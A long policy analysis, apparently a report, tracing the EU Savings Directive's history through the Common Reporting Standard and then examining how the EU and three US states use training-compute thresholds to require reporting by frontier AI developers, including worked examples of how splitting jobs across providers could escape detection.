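The shift from interest to dividends was already under way in 2000, the first year of the data, and it reversed in 2006, the first full year of the directive. Hemmelgarn and Nicodème suggest low interest rates as a cause. Households' share of all interest paid in the economy also fell, from 19.4% in 2004 to 16.9% in 2006, but this was because financial companies were receiving more.

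The European Commission later extended the figures to 2009, for a slightly different group of countries. Interest rose from 25% of households' investment income in 2005 to 30% in 2008, then fell to 23% in 2009 when interest rates collapsed.

Hemmelgarn and Nicodème also used regressions to estimate the directive's effect on the interest share, controlling for inflation, growth and deposit rates. Two of their three versions show statistically significant falls of 0.22 and 0.25. If they measured the share as a fraction, as seems likely, those are falls of more than 20 percentage points, which is hard to believe when the average share was about 28% and barely moved. The third version, which does not control for permanent differences between countries, shows a smaller fall that could be due to chance. When they left out inflation, none of the effects was significant. They concluded that the regressions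 showed no robust effect. The directive also started in almost all the countries at once, so the estimates could reflect anything else that happened in the EU at that time.

Interest from domestic banks would have hidden even widespread product switching, as in the test of total interest. EU households received about €266 billion of interest in 2009. The interest that banks reported under the directive that year, plus the income implied by the withholding tax, was about €5.6 billion, or 2% of that total. If savers had already moved an equal amount of income from interest to dividends, the interest share would have fallen by only half a percentage point. It fell by seven points between 2008 and 2009 for other reasons. The Commission added that income people were hiding from the tax office was unlikely to appear in the national accounts.

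A change in British survey methods also distorts the figures on what households owned. Deposits, loans and debt securities fell from 28.7% of households' financial assets in 1999 to 25.5% in 2009, while derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on some other asset or rate, rose from 1% to 18%. The Commission took the growth of derivatives as support for covering structured products. But the figures attributed 85% of the derivatives to British households, at about €95,000 per inhabitant, and the large amounts first appeared in 2006 because of the new survey methods. Without derivatives, the share of deposits, loans and debt securities rose slightly, from 29% to 31%.

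Andorra is therefore the only place where the figures come close to showing that savers switched products because of the directive, and even there nobody has matched the new policyholders to the old depositors. Elsewhere in Europe, switching is inferred from the fact that close substitutes were on sale and savers with hidden accounts had a reason to buy them. The inference is strongest for unit-linked insurance and notes with guaranteed capital, but no available figure measures how much money moved into either.

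## How the exemption was meant to end, and what replaced the directive

Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg had to stop withholding tax and begin reporting once certain other countries agreed to exchange information, but governments never met this condition. The directive's start also depended on other countries, and governments met that condition six months late.

### A common starting date

Under Article 17(2) of the *European Directive on the Taxation of Savings*, member states would apply the rules only if Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Switzerland applied equivalent measures from the same date. The dependent and associated territories also had to begin on that date, either by reporting interest or by withholding tax. According to the preamble, savers would otherwise move their money to places that had not joined. The preamble listed the United States among those places, but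 Article 17 did not make the start depend on US participation.

The Council had to decide by mid-2004 whether everyone would be ready for 1 January 2005. Unless it found that they would be, it had to choose a new date. Both decisions required unanimity.

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision on the signature of the Agreement* (2004) explains that Switzerland had to apply its savings agreement only if every member state and every other country and territory on a list started on the same day. Each member state could insist on the same condition. So 25 member states and 15 outside jurisdictions had to start together, and any one of them could hold up the other 39. The Swiss list also included the United States, which signed no savings agreement, but Switzerland accepted in an exchange of letters that the condition would be met.

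Switzerland seems to have used this position to bargain. In April 2004 the Financial Times reported, according to a summary by European Sources Online, that the Swiss wanted concessions on the Schengen Convention, which governs border controls, before signing. Agence Europe's *Council gives Commission 15 days to clarify date for tax on savings* reports that commissioner Frits Bolkestein later announced that the Council considered all substantive questions with the outside countries and territories resolved.

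Swissinfo's *EU to delay new tax regime* reported that Swiss officials had ruled out completing their parliamentary procedures by 1 January. They thought 1 July was possible if there was no referendum, but an anti-EU coalition was already planning to demand one. The Swiss Bankers Association resented the blame, and its spokesman said the banks had spent a year preparing and were still waiting for the EU to define basic terms such as "interest" and "paying agent". The Commission said some of the other non-EU countries would not have been ready by January either.

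The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 19 July 2004* (2004) moved the directive's start to 1 July 2005. In April 2005, ministers reviewed progress on ratification and planned a final review for 7 June, Agence Europe's *Member States stick to 1 July for entry into force* (2005) reported. The Swiss government's *Taxation of savings income agreement enters into force* (2005), dated 24 June, confirmed that the agreement would take effect on 1 July.

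Forty governments could have delayed the start, but it slipped by only six months. One likely reason is that the condition required fairly little of countries with bank secrecy, which could withhold tax instead of reporting. The Swiss government emphasised that the agreement upheld its bank secrecy. Everyone on the list also had to start together, so none of them risked losing customers to another that started later. The Council also had to set a new deadline if one was missed.

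### An exemption with no fixed end

Article 10, which governed the end of the exemption, contained no deadline, and it asked countries with bank secrecy to begin giving it up. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg could go on withholding tax until two things had happened:

- The EU had agreements in force with all five European non-member states under which they would answer requests for information about interest, following a model that the OECD had published in 2002. They also had to keep withholding tax at the directive's rates.
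- The Council had agreed unanimously that the United States was committed to exchange on request under the same model.

The exemption would last until the end of the first full fiscal year after the later of these events. For example, if the last of the five agreements had taken effect in March 2010 and the Council had made its finding about the United States in October 2011, Luxembourg would have withheld tax until the end of 2012 and reported interest from 2013.

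Any of the five outside states could keep the exemption from ending by refusing to sign its agreement. San Marino, with some 30,000 inhabitants, could in principle have kept German tax offices from learning about accounts in Luxembourg. Any member state could also block the end of the exemption, because the Council had to approve both the five agreements and the finding about the United States unanimously. Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg therefore had a veto over the end of their own exemption. Any of them could vote against the finding even if the United States answered every request it received, and the Council had no deadline for voting.

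Luxembourg and Austria had good reasons to wait, because while the exemption lasted, their banks could offer foreign customers a secrecy that banks in France or Germany could not. Luxembourg's banks held assets worth about 24 times the country's annual output, according to figures in *The Power Politics of International Tax Cooperation* (Hakelberg 2014), a working paper on why the two governments eventually gave in. Austria's banks were about as large relative to its economy as those of France and Germany, so the size of the sector explains Luxembourg's position better than Austria's.

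They also had reason to fear losing savers to Switzerland once the exemption ended. The preamble says the exemption was meant to "avoid differences in treatment" between the three states and their competitors outside the EU. But Article 10 required from Switzerland only exchange on request, while Luxembourg would have had to report every saver automatically. The woman in Trier could then have avoided the report by moving her account from Luxembourg to Zurich.

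A financial centre gains more from secrecy as others give it up. If ten centres each hold €10 billion of hidden savings and nine begin to report them, much of the €90 billion held in those nine may move to the tenth. Hakelberg notes that economists expected cooperation against tax evasion to fail because some country would always profit from staying out.

Belgium cared less about its exemption. Hakelberg writes that Belgium had chosen to withhold tax mainly because its capital market was closely tied to Luxembourg's. Article 10(3) let each of the three states switch to reporting at any time, and Belgium was the first to do so.

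### The 2008 proposal

Article 18 required the Commission to report on the directive every three years and propose any necessary amendments. The Commission first reported in September 2008 and proposed amendments on 13 November. Parltrack, a website that follows EU legislation, summarises them in *Taxation of savings income in the form of interest payments*.

The proposal's most important change was a *look-through* rule for listed types of companies, trusts and foundations in non-EU countries that did not tax them. A bank would have had to identify the individual behind such an entity using what it already knew from its anti-money-laundering checks. If the woman in Trier owned her Luxembourg account through a Panamanian company of a listed type, the bank would have treated the interest as hers and withheld tax from it.

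Trusts and similar structures inside the EU that paid no tax on their income would have had a clearer duty to report interest or withhold tax as soon as they received a payment, even if they had not yet given any money to a beneficiary. The Commission also drew up a list of these structures to help firms recognise them.

The definition of interest would also have widened to cover any security that guaranteed at least 95% of the saver's capital and had a return whose terms were set at the outset. The structured note that guaranteed the woman in Trier her €50,000 back would have counted. So would a life insurance policy if its return came strictly from interest and its insurance cover averaged less than 5% of the capital. Her unit-linked policy, invested in bonds, would have counted because its insurance cover was 1%. The rules would have covered all investment funds that had invested in debt,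 whatever their legal form.

The proposal did not set an end date for the withholding tax, but in April 2009 the European Parliament voted by 351 to 27 to end the exemption by 1 July 2014. It also wanted withholding states to keep only 10% of the revenue instead of 25%. A fixed date would have removed much of what Austria and Luxembourg could gain by delaying. But the Council only had to consult Parliament on tax matters and could ignore its amendments.

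### How Austria and Luxembourg held up the reform

At their London summit in the spring of 2009, after the financial crisis, G20 leaders declared that the era of banking secrecy was over. The OECD published a list of countries that did not meet its standards for tax cooperation. All five European states with savings agreements responded by accepting the standard for exchange on request. Article 10 required this kind of exchange of them, so the exemption came closer to ending, but they still had to accept it in agreements with the EU.

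The Commission finished negotiating an agreement on tax fraud and tax cooperation with Liechtenstein that year. Under the draft, neither side could refuse to help solely because a bank held the information. In June 2009 the Commission asked for permission to negotiate similar agreements with the other four states. Three years later, the Council had neither adopted the Liechtenstein agreement nor given permission to negotiate the others, the Commission complained in its *Follow up to the European Parliament resolution*.

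The amendments to the Savings Directive had also stalled. By June 2012 governments had agreed on all but a few technical points, according to the Council of the European Union's *ECOFIN report to the European Council on Tax issues* (2012). But Austria and Luxembourg would not adopt the amendments until Switzerland and the other four had to make equivalent changes. The Commission therefore asked for a mandate to negotiate those changes. All the other member states could accept the draft mandate, but Austria and Luxembourg blocked it.

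The two governments said they would accept a mandate limited to equivalent measures. The other member states wanted it also to let the EU bring the existing provisions for exchange on request up to the international standard. The disagreement mattered because Article 10 required, among other things, a Swiss agreement on exchange on request before Luxembourg had to report. A narrower mandate could have closed loopholes in Switzerland while leaving Luxembourg's exemption as secure as before. The Council's report does not give this as the motive, but Hakelberg, who interviewed the Commission official in charge of savings taxation, says the two governments wanted to prolong the exemption.

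Their public argument was that Swiss banks should not profit from stricter EU rules. The concern was reasonable, given how sharply EU residents' deposits in Switzerland had fallen when the withholding tax began there, but it is a much less convincing reason for blocking talks with the Swiss.

Germany and the United Kingdom made it easier for Austria and Luxembourg to hold out. In 2004 both had been among the countries that wanted Switzerland to report account holders automatically, according to Swissinfo. But by August 2011 Germany was about to conclude a deal under which Swiss banks would tax German customers' investment income and pass on the money without naming the customers, along with a one-off payment for past evasion. Britain was negotiating something similar. *Swiss-German tax treaty undermines prospects for European tax cooperation* (2011), a post by the campaign group Eurodad on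 Tax Research UK, argued that this would strengthen Austria and Luxembourg. The post misdescribes how the Savings Directive worked, but its political point is sound, because it was hard for Germany to insist that anonymous withholding was unacceptable in Luxembourg while accepting it in Switzerland.

According to International Tax Review's *EC's Semeta is right to demand better European tax cooperation*, member states had to revise their deals with Switzerland because of concerns that they had conceded too much and were undermining stricter EU rules.

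### How US law changed the bargaining

The United States put pressure on the banks themselves. Congress passed FATCA in 2010, and it took effect on 1 July 2014. It required foreign financial institutions to report to the US tax authority the balances of accounts held by US persons, and the interest, dividends and other income credited to them. Institutions that refused faced a 30% tax on certain payments from the United States. The tax also applied to the proceeds of selling certain US investments, so a bank that sold them for $50 million could have lost $15 million even if it had made no profit.

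Few international banks could do without US markets. Hakelberg points out that the US stock market made up 55% to 60% of the combined value of the world's five largest stock markets between 2008 and 2012. The EU had no comparable threat to make against Luxembourg, whose banks were inside its single market.

FATCA covered only accounts connected with US persons, so it did not by itself give Germany any information about the woman in Trier. But the EU's 2011 directive on administrative cooperation, which replaced its 1977 rules on mutual assistance, contained a *most-favoured-nation clause*. Under this clause, Article 19, a member state that cooperated more widely with a country outside the EU could not refuse the same cooperation to another member state. If Luxembourg agreed to send the United States automatic reports on American customers, Germany could demand automatic reports on German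 ones.

The finance ministers of France, Germany, Italy, Spain and the United Kingdom used this clause in the spring of 2013. They wrote to the EU's tax commissioner that they were working with the United States on a FATCA-based pilot for exchanging data among themselves. They invited other member states to join and urged that the clause be applied effectively. The commissioner and the ministers made clear they were willing to go to the European Court of Justice.

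The next day Jean-Claude Juncker, Luxembourg's prime minister, announced that his country would report interest automatically from 1 January 2015. He told parliament, in Hakelberg's translation, that "we do it because the Americans do not leave us a choice". He said that an international financial centre could not cut itself off from American finance, and that Luxembourg could not refuse Europeans what it had to give the Americans. He still thought a withholding tax more effective than reporting. Austria's finance minister promised to "fight like a lion" for bank secrecy.

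FATCA also reduced the risk that customers would move elsewhere, because the United States wanted the same information from every financial centre that did business with it. It had signed agreements with 18 jurisdictions, including Switzerland, by the time Hakelberg wrote. In August 2013 the Swiss government accepted that automatic exchange would become the global standard and promised to help design it. G20 leaders committed to the standard that year and asked the OECD for a working model by mid-2014.

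Luxembourg and Austria still did not immediately agree to the amended Savings Directive. At a meeting of finance ministers on 14 May 2013, they accepted the mandate to negotiate with Switzerland and the other four states, but not the amendments. A week later, EU leaders, including those of Luxembourg and Austria, called for the amendments to be adopted by the end of the year. In December the leaders postponed adoption again, to March 2014. Luxembourg's new finance minister argued that month that the directive had to be consistent with the OECD's forthcoming standard.

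The Council adopted the amendments on 24 March 2014, as Directive 2014/48/EU, more than five years after the Commission had proposed them. They passed without debate at a meeting of agriculture and fisheries ministers. The final text kept the look-through rule and the wider definition of interest in modified form. It also required banks to record both a saver's date and place of birth and any tax number, and governments to provide statistics. These changes dealt with tax offices' difficulty in matching reports to taxpayers and the Commission's difficulty in adding the reports up.

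### From the Savings Directive to the Common Reporting Standard

Member states had until January 2016 to put the amendments into national law and were to apply them from January 2017, but they never did. On 21 March 2014, three days before the Council adopted the amendments, EU leaders had already asked it to align EU law with the OECD's new global standard. The OECD released that standard, the Common Reporting Standard, in July. On 9 December ministers adopted Directive 2014/107/EU, which added it to the 2011 directive on administrative cooperation.

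Banks would then have had to follow two sets of rules that mostly covered the same accounts. *Council Directive (EU) 2015/2060*, which repealed the Savings Directive on 10 November 2015, explains that the new rules were generally broader and took precedence where the two overlapped. The Savings Directive alone still covered only a few cases, and the Council judged that keeping a second reporting system for them would cost more than it was worth. The repeal also meant that member states no longer had to implement the 2014 amendments.

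Of the three exempt states, Belgium and Luxembourg gave up the exemption by choice, and Austria kept it until the directive ended. Belgium switched from withholding tax to reporting in 2010, according to Hakelberg, who relies on a Commission document. A summary of a Council debate in February 2011 lists only Austria and Luxembourg as withholding states. Luxembourg began reporting in January 2015, as Juncker had promised. Austria had obtained an extra year to introduce the CRS, so the repeal kept the Savings Directive in force there for a year longer, until the end of 2016.

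This table compares the original Savings Directive with the CRS.

| | Savings Directive | Common Reporting Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Account holders | Individuals, with narrow rules for some partnerships and similar entities | Individuals and entities, including the people who control shell companies and trusts |
| Income | Interest, including some income from funds | Interest, dividends, proceeds from selling financial assets, and income from certain insurance contracts |
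| Account balance | Not reported | Reported each year |
| Countries | EU member states and 15 outside jurisdictions | More than 100 jurisdictions, but not the United States |
| Withholding tax as an alternative | Yes, in 14 jurisdictions at the start | No |

Under the CRS, the woman in Trier could no longer avoid a report by putting a Panamanian company's name on her account, buying shares or moving the money to Singapore. Her tax office would also learn her account balance, which the Savings Directive had not required banks to report. But the EU's first exchange under the new rules was not due until September 2017, and Hong Kong, Panama and Singapore had committed to start in 2018. A saver who had used one of those places in 2005 to avoid the withholding tax therefore had about thirteen years before her tax office could receive automatic reports from there.

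The United States has kept to FATCA instead of joining the CRS, and it sends other countries less information than it demands from their banks. It was also the country the Council would have had to judge under Article 10.

### Whether the directive led to the CRS or delayed it

The Savings Directive can look like the first version of the CRS. Giegold (2017) observes in *How Luxembourg resisted European tax cooperation and made money with its circumvention* that the EU had automatic exchange before the G20 adopted it as a standard. By the time the OECD released the CRS, European tax authorities had exchanged bank data every year for nine years. They had a common electronic format and knew how important tax numbers were. In 2008, the Commission had also proposed that banks use their anti-money-laundering records to identify the people behind companies and trusts, and the CRS uses those records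 for the same purpose.

But this similarity does not prove that the CRS was based on the directive. The five finance ministers wrote in 2013 that their pilot would be based on FATCA, not the Savings Directive. The CRS resembles FATCA more closely, since both cover account balances and several kinds of income. Even the format that EU tax offices used for the directive was adapted from an earlier OECD one. Experience with the directive must have made it easier for European governments to adopt the CRS, but there is no direct evidence of how much the directive shaped the standard itself.

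The evidence that FATCA changed Luxembourg's position is much stronger. Luxembourg had blocked the reform since 2008, and when Juncker abandoned that position, he said the Americans had forced him to. Hakelberg considered other explanations, including government debt, the parties in power and public attitudes to fairness. None accounts for the change, since Luxembourg still had very little debt and both countries' governments still preferred withholding. Giegold also concludes that American pressure was decisive.

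These three accounts are not fully independent. Giegold, a Green member of the European Parliament, wrote his paper for a hearing at which Juncker was to testify, and one of the two people Hakelberg interviewed was Giegold's tax adviser. Juncker had a reason to blame Washington for an unpopular concession. Still, the timing supports all three accounts, as does the fact that years of pressure from other member states had achieved little.

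FATCA does not explain everything. Belgium decided to report before FATCA, around the time of the G20's campaign against bank secrecy. And without the most-favoured-nation clause, Luxembourg could have reported American customers to the United States while keeping German ones secret. Member states had written that clause themselves, and the five ministers knew what to ask for because their own countries had been exchanging interest reports since 2005. Luxembourg agreed to report before any court ruled on the clause's scope, so the clause's legal force remains uncertain.

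Giegold also argues that the exemption weakened the whole system, because once the EU had let three of its own members withhold tax, it could not refuse Switzerland or Jersey the same option. This argument has some merit, although Switzerland had its own reasons for defending bank secrecy and might have refused to report anyway.

It is harder to say whether the directive delayed broader rules. The five years lost after 2008 resulted mainly from the unanimity requirement, which would have applied to any EU tax law. The directive added a legal link between reporting in Luxembourg and concessions by Switzerland, but set no deadline for either. Luxembourg had demanded such a link since the Feira summit in 2000 and would probably have vetoed a directive without one. Twelve of the fifteen member states might then have agreed separately to exchange reports, but Luxembourg would have had no duty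 to report or withhold tax.

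## What compute reporting rules now require

Banks could report interest fairly easily because they already calculated it. Governments that want to know who is building the most powerful AI models have looked for something as easy to count, and several have chosen *training compute*, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its unit is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single calculation such as multiplying two numbers. The largest training runs need thousands of specialised chips, called accelerators, for weeks or months. Some developers own these chips, and others rent them from a *compute provider*, a company that operates the data centres.

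### Why governments chose to count operations

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three advantages of regulating compute rather than data or algorithms. Large training runs are hard to hide because they need a lot of equipment and electricity. Governments can control who gets the best chips, as the United States does with its export restrictions. And operations can be counted, so a law can set a numerical threshold.

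The hardware also comes from few manufacturers, but it then passes through many resellers. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors of Nvidia's chips but describes a diffuse network of smaller resellers around the world. It concludes that following every chip through all its paperwork would not be feasible.

However, compute is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Better training methods let developers build equally capable models with fewer operations, so a fixed threshold will miss more and more of them. Meanwhile, Ansari reports that the compute used for leading models has doubled about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs grow from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP in about twenty months, and a threshold meant for a few exceptional models soon covers many.

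*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) still prefers compute to tests of dangerous abilities as the main trigger, because testers can look only for dangers they have thought of. It would use tests to adjust the compute threshold. For example, regulators would have a reason to lower the threshold if a new model matched an older one's performance with a third of the compute.

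### How to calculate training compute

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) were published in July 2025, shortly before the EU's rules began to apply. In their annex, the European Commission (2025) gives this formula:

*C = N × L × H × U*

*C* is the training compute, *N* the number of accelerators, *L* the number of seconds they run, and *H* the maximum number of operations each can perform per second. *U* is utilisation, the share of that maximum they achieve.

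Suppose a Canadian developer rents 20,000 accelerators from a compute provider in Sweden for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds. Each can perform up to 10¹⁵ operations a second, and utilisation averages 40%. The training compute is:

*20,000 × 7,776,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 ≈ 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP*

The job passes 10²⁵ FLOP after about two weeks. It would need about 145 days to reach 10²⁶.

Suppose the developer runs a second job of the same size with a provider in Texas. The two jobs together use about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though each provider has supplied less than 10²⁶. If both jobs train the same model, that model is above 10²⁶, but only the developer can see this from its own records. If they train separate models, neither is above 10²⁶.

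Each provider may also be unsure about its own share. Ansari notes that providers already record the type of chip, the hours of use and the power consumed for billing and other business purposes. These records provide three of the four numbers in the formula, but not utilisation, which depends largely on how well the customer's software runs. If the Swedish provider assumed 100% utilisation instead of 40%, it would calculate 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP and wrongly conclude that its customer had passed 10²⁶.

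The developer can also check the result using the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) and the number of tokens (the pieces of text used in training), which the compute provider normally doesn't know. For many language models, training compute is roughly six times the product of these two numbers. A model with 500 billion parameters trained on 20.7 trillion tokens would also need about 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

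For the EU threshold, the Commission generally wants developers to count all computation that contributes to a model's abilities. If a developer generates 100 artificial training examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the computation used to generate all 100, unless the examples are publicly accessible. Developers can leave out safety tests and failed experiments.

The total can also leave out the compute used to train a larger model from which the new one learns, a technique called distillation. A developer could therefore use 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train a large model and 5 × 10²⁴ to train a smaller one that learns from it, and the smaller model's total would stay below 10²⁵. Leaving out the larger model simplifies the calculation, but the total may then be a poor guide to how capable the smaller model is.

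The Commission accepts estimates that the developer believes are accurate to within 30%. A developer that estimates 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could have used almost 1.2 × 10²⁵, so the margin matters for models close to the threshold. The Commission expects developers to document their assumptions.

### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP (European Commission, *Article 51*). The Act classifies such a model as having *systemic risk* and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, but the Act has no formula for doing so.

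The European Commission's *Article 52* requires a model's "provider" to notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will. The provider here is the developer, not the company that supplies the computing power. The notice must contain the information needed to show that the model qualifies, which for this threshold would presumably include an estimate of training compute.

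The Canadian developer would therefore not wait until its first job passed 10²⁵ FLOP. It has to reserve the chips in advance, so it would probably know before training began that the model would qualify. *Recital 112*, a passage from the Act's preamble reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, makes the same point about planning.

The developer can argue in its notice that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size. If the Commission disagrees, the model stays in the category. The Commission publishes a list of these models while protecting trade secrets. If it discovers a model that nobody has reported, it can add that model to the list.

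The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not impose fines until a year later. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the Act's rules.

The law covers companies outside the EU that place models on the EU market, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Canadian developer would have to notify the Commission if it offered the model to customers in Germany, even if it had done all the training in Texas. If it offered the model only in Canada, it would generally not have to notify, even though half the training took place in Sweden. The Swedish compute provider has nothing to report under Article 52 in either case.

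### The laws in California, New York and Illinois

Three American states have passed similar laws on *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training and any later training by the developer, so the Canadian developer has to add its Swedish and Texan jobs together if they train the same model. Most duties apply only to *large frontier developers*, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

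The table compares these laws with the EU's notification duty.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developer | Developer | Developer | Developer |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| What the authority receives | Notice that a model qualifies, with supporting information | Safety incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | Owners and contacts, safety incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | Owners and contacts, safety incidents and audit reports |
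| Who receives it | European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Usual deadline | Two weeks | 15 days for incidents | 72 hours for incidents | 72 hours for incidents |
| Timing | In force since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Enacted September 2025 | In force from January 2027 | First duties from January 2027, most from January 2028 |

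California's law, whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of how they assessed the risks from using their models internally. All frontier developers, large or not, must report certain incidents, such as losing control of a model in a way that causes death or injury.

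They must also publish a short report when they release a new model, stating its release date, the languages it supports, its intended uses and a few similar facts. Neither this report nor an incident report has to include training compute. California thus uses compute to decide which developers the law covers, but does not require them to tell the state how much they used.

New York enacted its law in December 2025. The governor signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large developer from developing or offering a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement must name the company, its offices, its contacts and its main owners, including anyone with at least 5% of a privately held company. The developer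 must renew it every two years, or sooner if the information changes significantly.

The listed items again do not include compute. But the statement must also contain whatever information the new office requires, so the office may be able to ask for a compute figure without a new law.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* borrows much from California's law and uses nearly identical words to describe several of the topics that a developer's safety plan must cover. The main addition is an annual independent audit of whether large developers follow their plans. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* reports that the state's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive the full audits, while the public will see redacted summaries.

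Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says the law's whistleblower protections begin in January 2027, but National Law Review puts them a year later. Both say ownership disclosures start in 2027 and audits in 2028.

All three laws can apply to developers based elsewhere. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, it is enough that people in the state can access the model. Only a handful of models exceeded 10²⁶ FLOP in mid-2026, but Mondaq cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

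### Whether anyone can check the developer's figure

These four laws require AI developers to report on themselves, whereas the Savings Directive required banks to report on their customers. A cloud company that trains its own large model is covered as a developer. If it only rents out the chips, these provisions don't require it to report the customer's training run.

It makes sense to ask the developer because it knows the purpose of each job, the utilisation and how many jobs went into one model. It also has the safety information that the states mainly want. A compute provider could report that a customer had used 20,000 accelerators for 90 days, but might not know whether the customer was training one model, training several or answering users' questions.

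However, the authority has no routine second source for checking a developer's figures. Suppose the Canadian developer tells nobody about the Texan job and claims that its model used only 6.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The model would appear to fall outside all three state laws. The states could still learn the truth from an employee or an investigation, but they would receive no report from the Texan provider to check the claim against. Ansari found that neither the EU nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to verify such figures.

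From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to change the state law's definitions, and must consider whether outsiders can verify which developers are covered. The EU has stronger tools for individual cases, because the Commission can demand information from a developer and evaluate its models, but it must first have a reason to look at that developer.

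### The federal order of 2023

In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 briefly required reports from developers whose training runs exceeded a compute threshold. According to Ansari, it also covered cloud providers with clusters that could perform more than 10²⁰ operations a second and had network connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. The order called for cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers.

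The cluster threshold was too high to cover the Canadian developer's 20,000 accelerators in Texas, which could perform at most 2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second, a fifth of the limit. A provider would have needed more than 100,000 of these chips in one cluster to exceed the limit. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the limit would take only 29 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. Several smaller clusters could produce the same total over a longer period without any of them qualifying.

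In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. It had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so regular reporting under the order never began. Mondaq describes a newer Trump order that sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. That order has no compute threshold and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models to cover.

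Ansari argues that the 2023 order proved compute reporting administratively workable, even though nobody had tested how accurate the reports would be if companies tried to cheat. That seems too generous, because the order lasted fifteen months and its routine reporting system remained a proposal. The order showed that a government could write reporting duties and define a cluster, but it provided little experience of collecting reports year after year.

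Avellar and Grunewald note that one existing American export-control programme requires data centres approved as "validated end users" to keep an inventory of their chips and report twice a year. The programme is meant to keep controlled chips from being diverted, and it covers only participating data centres.

### Proposals for compute providers to report

Several recent proposals would give compute providers a larger role. The simplest would have them verify who their customers are, as banks do. Ansari describes checks on the customer's owners, key staff and stated purpose. A single provider could do this fairly easily, but a customer it turned away could go to another provider or split its work among several.

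Ansari also discusses a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for providers to keep a running total of each customer's accelerator-hours. A provider would receive a warning when the total reached a set fraction of the legal threshold and would not have to look at the customer's data or code.

With the chips in the Canadian example, 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 69 million accelerator-hours, so a warning set at half that amount would trigger at about 35 million. The Swedish and Texan jobs each use 43.2 million, so both providers would receive a warning. If the developer split the same work equally among three providers, each would count only 28.8 million hours and none would receive a warning.

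An authority could catch this by adding up the totals from all providers. If every provider reported each customer's accelerator-hours twice a year, the authority would find 86.4 million hours under the Canadian developer's name, however many providers the developer had used. None of the four laws requires such reports. Even with them, the authority would have to keep a running total, because a 90-day job that began on 17 November would fall half into one report and half into the next. It would also need to know when two customers with different names belonged to the same group.

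Even a correct total would show only that the customer had used enough compute to train a large model, so the authority would still have to ask what the customer had done with it. Software can help distinguish training from other work, and Ansari cites classifiers that recognised AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But researchers have not systematically tested these classifiers on customers who try to disguise their training, and the classifiers become less accurate when a customer spreads the work over several providers.

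Avellar and Grunewald looked for methods that the United States could introduce within about a year to enforce its chip export controls. One method is to audit how much computing capacity cloud providers have supplied to customers, which would produce much the same information as customer totals. They rate these audits as new and moderately effective. Identity checks are already well established, but Avellar and Grunewald also rate them as moderately effective and warn that a check before a sale does not show what the buyer does later.

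One proposal would have companies and accredited private auditors do much of the work, because the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the export controls, has a small budget and outdated technology. No system for accrediting such auditors exists yet. Those controls also largely exclude cloud access to chips, so a general duty on cloud providers would need new rules.

### Declarations between governments

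Current laws apply to foreign companies, but they do not set up automatic exchange between governments. California may pass incident reports to the federal government and state agencies, but its law does not mention foreign authorities. New York's office has discretion to share reports with "other governmental entities". Article 52 has no schedule for sending the Commission's notifications abroad, so Canada would not automatically receive a copy if the Canadian developer notified the Commission.

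Proposals for states to exchange information about compute mostly concern future treaties to limit dangerous AI development. Scher and Thiergart (2024) suggest reading *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* as an answer to how the United States and China could check each other's compliance. Governments would first declare where their AI chips were. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure they stayed there.

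Each data centre would then account for what its chips had done. Suppose a centre with 20,000 accelerators had 43.2 million accelerator-hours available over 90 days, and inspectors could confirm what it had done with 40 million of them. At 40% utilisation, the remaining 3.2 million hours could produce about 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is far too little for a secret training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, but 22 similar centres with the same gap could together provide enough. Scher and Thiergart therefore think that inspectors may have to monitor fairly small data centres too.

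Checking the declared work is harder than counting hours. Inspectors could rerun part of a job and compare the results, but a government would not want a rival to see its models or code. Both sides would need a data centre they trusted to keep them secret.

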